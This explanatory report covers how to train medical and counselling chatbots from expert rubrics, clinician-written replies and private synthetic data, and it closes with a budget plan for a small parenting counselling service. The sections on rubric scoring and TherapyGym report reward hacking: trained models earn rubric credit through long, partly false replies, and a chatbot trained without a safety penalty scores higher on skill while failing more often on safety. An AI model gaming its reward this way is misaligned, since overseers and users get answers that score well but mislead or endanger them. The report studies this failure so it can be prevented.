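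Training a model to imitate good replies may not improve its answers to new questions. In a pilot for *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 questions from HealthBench and had GPT-5.1 write three replies to each, with access to the physicians' criteria and a physician's ideal reply. They fine-tuned the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 9,000 replies. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no sustained improvement. Physicians did not write the replies used for training, and a larger model might have generalised better. Still, a team should test a fine-tuned model on new questions before paying for more demonstrations.

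### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The fullest public account of a company combining real conversations with expert work is OpenAI's description of its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of potential harm.
2. Measure it with tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental-health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
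4. Train the model further and change the product to reduce unsafe outcomes.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

Real conversations therefore helped OpenAI find problems, while clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated more than 1,800 replies.

| Subject | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
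| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% (n = 507) |

The automated scores and the expert ratings use different baselines, so the size of the improvement on one can't be checked against the other. The experts' figures are also relative, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% undesired replies to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, and OpenAI does not report which.

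The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. Because OpenAI built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around its existing models' failures, a new model could score higher partly because it fails on different cases. OpenAI also estimates that replies falling short of its policies became 65–80% less common in real traffic. This estimate is closer to what users experience, but it depends on classifiers whose error rates OpenAI has not published. For suicide and self-harm, it also covers a period when the company was adding other safeguards.

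OpenAI did not disclose how many ideal responses the clinicians wrote, whether the training data included any real user messages, or how much either contributed to the improvement. It reports no test that separates their effects, which would require at least four otherwise identical models: one trained with both real messages and ideal responses, one with only the messages, one with only the responses, and one with neither.

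OpenAI's 2026 updates do not fill this gap. In May, the company reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It had changed its policies and training with experts' help and introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. It did not describe the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The test covers everyday problems as well as emergencies, and outside researchers could use it to compare models trained on different sources.

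### Scoring replies against a rubric

Reinforcement learning can use experts' rubrics to reward the model's replies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical scoring formula:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides the criterion describes the reply and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe good behaviour, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe bad behaviour. The score is always between 0 and 1.

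Suppose a user writes, "I stopped my lithium two weeks ago and I've never felt better." The person may be well, or may be becoming manic. The model writes three replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about sleep, energy or racing thoughts | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises contacting the prescriber soon | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
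| Explains the risk of relapse | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user to restart the old dose without medical advice | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Reply A scores (5 + 4 + 6) / 20 = 0.75. It is three friendly sentences that ask how the user is sleeping and suggest calling the prescriber today. Reply B is 700 words long and wrongly claims that lithium protects people for three months after the last dose. It still gets full marks, because no criterion covers length or that false claim.

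A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here about 0.82, so training would make B more likely and A and C less likely, although a clinician could easily prefer A. Changing the last weight to −20 would lower C's score to 0.41 and raise A's to 0.85, but B would still score 1.00. The rubric needs a criterion that penalises false or irrelevant statements, and the grader needs to be able to recognise them.

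### How a model can score well without helping

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, they found both graders that misapplied a rubric and rubrics that omitted something important. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, then checked the grading with three leading models. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

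The graders' most common error was to accept half of a two-part criterion. If a criterion requires the reply to ask about both suicidal thoughts and access to pills, a grader may give full credit for asking about only one. Experts can avoid this by splitting the criterion in two.

The rubrics were still a problem even with a better grader. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something was absent.

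Clinicians did not compare the replies, and the checkers may penalize long answers more than patients would. The rubrics also came from an automated process, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites research showing that model-written rubrics are still worse than expert-written ones. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

### Real medical questions with expert rubrics

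After their pilot, Lyu and colleagues scaled up to 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two candidate replies. Three physicians chose the better reply in each pair, and each physician agreed with the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time. This disagreement supports having experts relabel users' preferences, although the physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of pairs. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question based on the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested changes, and another had to approve the result.

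The researchers used these rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles, such as how to explain risk when a diagnosis needs a physical examination, and generated new rubrics from these principles.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hardest questions | HealthBench overall | Separate safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
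| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Generated from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Generated from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Physicians' revisions raised the overall HealthBench score by 4.1 points but lowered the safety score by 3.6. Most of the improvement on the hardest questions came before any revision, but the drafts already used the experts' preferences, which may have contributed to it. The physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, an average of about five minutes per question. If that time included the three preference judgements as well as the review and approval, each task took about a minute.

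Training on more questions seems to help more than training repeatedly on the same ones. Lyu and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 questions while keeping total computation constant. Performance improved each time they added questions, with the biggest gains between 1,000 and 5,000. This favours logs as a source of questions, although they didn't test whether 5,000 invented questions would have worked as well.

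Reusable criteria could save a small team a lot of clinician time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also found that models trained with general criteria performed competitively with models trained on rubrics people wrote for each case. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes using only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies, to make the reward more consistent. But training then gives no guidance on the questions where clinicians disagree. The grader does not always have to be stronger than the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B trained by grading its own replies to HealthBench's easy questions, then outscored o3 on the hard ones. Training and testing on the same style of rubric may have helped it.

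### TherapyGym

At Stanford, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to counselling. In *TherapyGym*, a chatbot practises cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients, and a language model grades each complete conversation, so the chatbot gets credit for things that a single reply can't show, such as setting an agenda and following it.

Two licensed practitioners first rated 116 simulated conversations on 11 therapy skills and four safety failures. The researchers dropped two skills on which the practitioners agreed poorly. On the rest, the best automated grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The reward for a conversation was

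R = Σ wᵢ · (skillᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼ · failureⱼ

Each skill score runs from 0 to 6, and each failure is scored 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. The failures are giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious difficulty with daily life. The weights wᵢ and λⱼ set how much each skill and failure counts.

Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating gave Qwen3-4B an average skill score of 0.10 out of 1 before training with this reward and 0.60 after. Its average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. Another version, trained without the safety penalty, showed that a chatbot can look like a much better therapist while becoming more dangerous. According to the automated grader, that version's skill still rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but its failure rate reached 43%, compared with 13% for the version trained with the penalty.

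The results do not show that the trained chatbot is ready for patients. Clinicians found that it still failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations. The rates for individual failures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test was very small. The original model was also given only two sentences of instructions. In a separate automated test, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.78 for skill without this training, so a service might gain more from choosing a stronger model than from the training.

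*TherapyGym* used no real users' messages. Its patients began as 106 written profiles, which software expanded to 13,093. Each conversation had only five messages from each side. A team with conversation logs could base some profiles on how its own users behave, including those who change the subject or leave.

### Synthetic messages made from logs

Some users might allow a company to learn from their chats but not want a clinician to read them. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed a way to replace real messages with artificial ones under differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result:

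1. Fine-tune a language model on users' messages with differential privacy.
2. Use it to generate about a million artificial messages.
3. Sort these into 1,000 clusters by meaning, count how many real messages are closest to each cluster, and add random noise to the counts.
4. Keep artificial messages in proportion to the noisy counts.

Clinicians can then answer the artificial messages without seeing any user's text. Ordinary training on the results doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee further.

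The method worked well for general use. Yu and colleagues started with 180,000 real messages and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the answers. They trained one model on artificial messages, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 5.98 that covered each message rather than each person, and another on the real messages. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on artificial messages beat a baseline model 67.8% of the time, and the model trained on real messages beat it 68.9% of the time. Without the method's last two steps, the figure for artificial messages was 62.7%.

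Rare cases are likely to disappear. At OpenAI's estimated rate for psychosis or mania, 180,000 messages would include about 18 relevant ones. The noise in Yu and colleagues' counts had a standard deviation of 10. Even if all 18 messages fell in one cluster, the noisy count could easily be from −2 to 38. If they were spread evenly over six clusters, each true count would be three, far smaller than the noise. The private model would also have to generate such messages in the first place.

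More recent work confirms that private text loses details. For *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) created a collection of texts about fictional creatures, with each tested fact appearing in about 200 of them. A model trained on ordinary synthetic copies answered 92.5% of questions correctly, while one trained on private copies at ε = 10 answered 3.86% correctly. A standard measure of the copies' overall similarity to the originals fell only from 0.83 to 0.73, so a team that checked only for similarity could miss the loss. With news articles, private copies began to help only for facts that appeared in about 600 articles. Training messages don't have to teach facts, so they may lose less of their value. But private copies could still lose unusual combinations of details, such as a parent who hides suicidal thoughts for fear of losing custody.

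Some methods leave out rare messages on purpose. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) generate text only from sufficiently large groups of similar messages, to avoid producing anything close to an unusual one. This protects people with unusual stories, but clinicians then have to write the examples of rare emergencies.

A team with permission to read its logs can use a simpler method. Someone summarises a conversation as a scenario, such as "asks about sleep, mentions stopping lithium in the fourth message, ignores questions about mood", and a clinician or a model writes a new conversation from the summary, so none of the user's wording enters training. This method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so the team must still change details that could identify someone. Vu and colleagues used open models on their own computers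 to generate sessions from clients' questionnaires, so they did not have to send the answers to an outside company.

Training on synthetic dialogues can reduce leaks of training data without making a model much worse. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* describes MindChat (2026), a counselling model trained on role-played synthetic dialogues. It was competitive with other models and revealed less about which records were in its training data. However, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a comparison in which synthetic therapy dialogues resembled real ones in their language but differed on important measures of how faithfully the therapist followed the treatment. The paper recommends adding small samples of de-identified real transcripts to tests. A team with only a few real conversations may do best to use many of them for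 testing.

### A plan for a small counselling service

Suppose a counselling service for new parents has 200 hours of clinician time and 300 chatbot conversations, each from a different user who agreed to let clinicians read the chat and to have it used for training. The service should first set aside 80 randomly chosen conversations for testing and keep the other 220 for development. With so few conversations, differential privacy would add too much noise to be useful.

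| Work | Clinician hours |
|---|---|
| Write a behaviour policy and about 15 reusable criteria | 20 |
| Write 40 emergency scenarios, at 45 minutes each | 30 |
| First test: two clinicians score 120 replies, at 10 minutes each | 40 |
| Correct 80 poor replies, at 45 minutes each including review | 60 |
| Second test, on the same 120 cases | 40 |
| Rescore 30 replies from the first test, mixed in with the new ones | 10 |
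| Total | 200 |

The first test should use a strong current model with careful instructions and no extra training. The model writes the next reply for each of the 80 real conversations and 40 emergencies. The service can also have the model check its draft against the criteria and revise it. Lyu and colleagues found that a similar procedure improved HealthBench scores without any training, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

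Suppose clinicians reject 20% of the replies to real conversations, or 16 of the 80. At that rate, two replies from each of the 220 development conversations would provide about 88 failures, enough for 80 corrections. An automated grader can look for these failures once the service has checked it against the clinicians' scores. The service then fine-tunes the model on the corrections and repeats the test. Having the clinicians rescore some of the old replies shows whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

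The service should count how many replies improved and how many got worse. If training fixed 12 of the 16 failures but made three good replies unacceptable, seven failures would remain. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The service should count replies to emergencies separately. Even if all 40 were acceptable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, so the service would need a person ready to take over in a crisis.

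Several results from the first test would change how the service spends the 60 hours set aside for corrections:

- If the clinicians often disagree with each other, they should settle the policy before correcting anything.
- If most failures have the same cause, such as naming a crisis line in the wrong country, the service should change the instructions and test again.
- If the model does well on the real conversations but badly on the emergencies, the clinicians should write about 20 full emergency dialogues, at three hours each.
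- If it does well on the emergencies but badly on the real conversations, the service should keep to the corrections and ask more users for consent.

The service should continue training only if the fine-tuned model does better than the model with careful instructions in the second test. Otherwise, it should keep the instructions, drop the fine-tuning, and use any further clinician hours to supervise live conversations.
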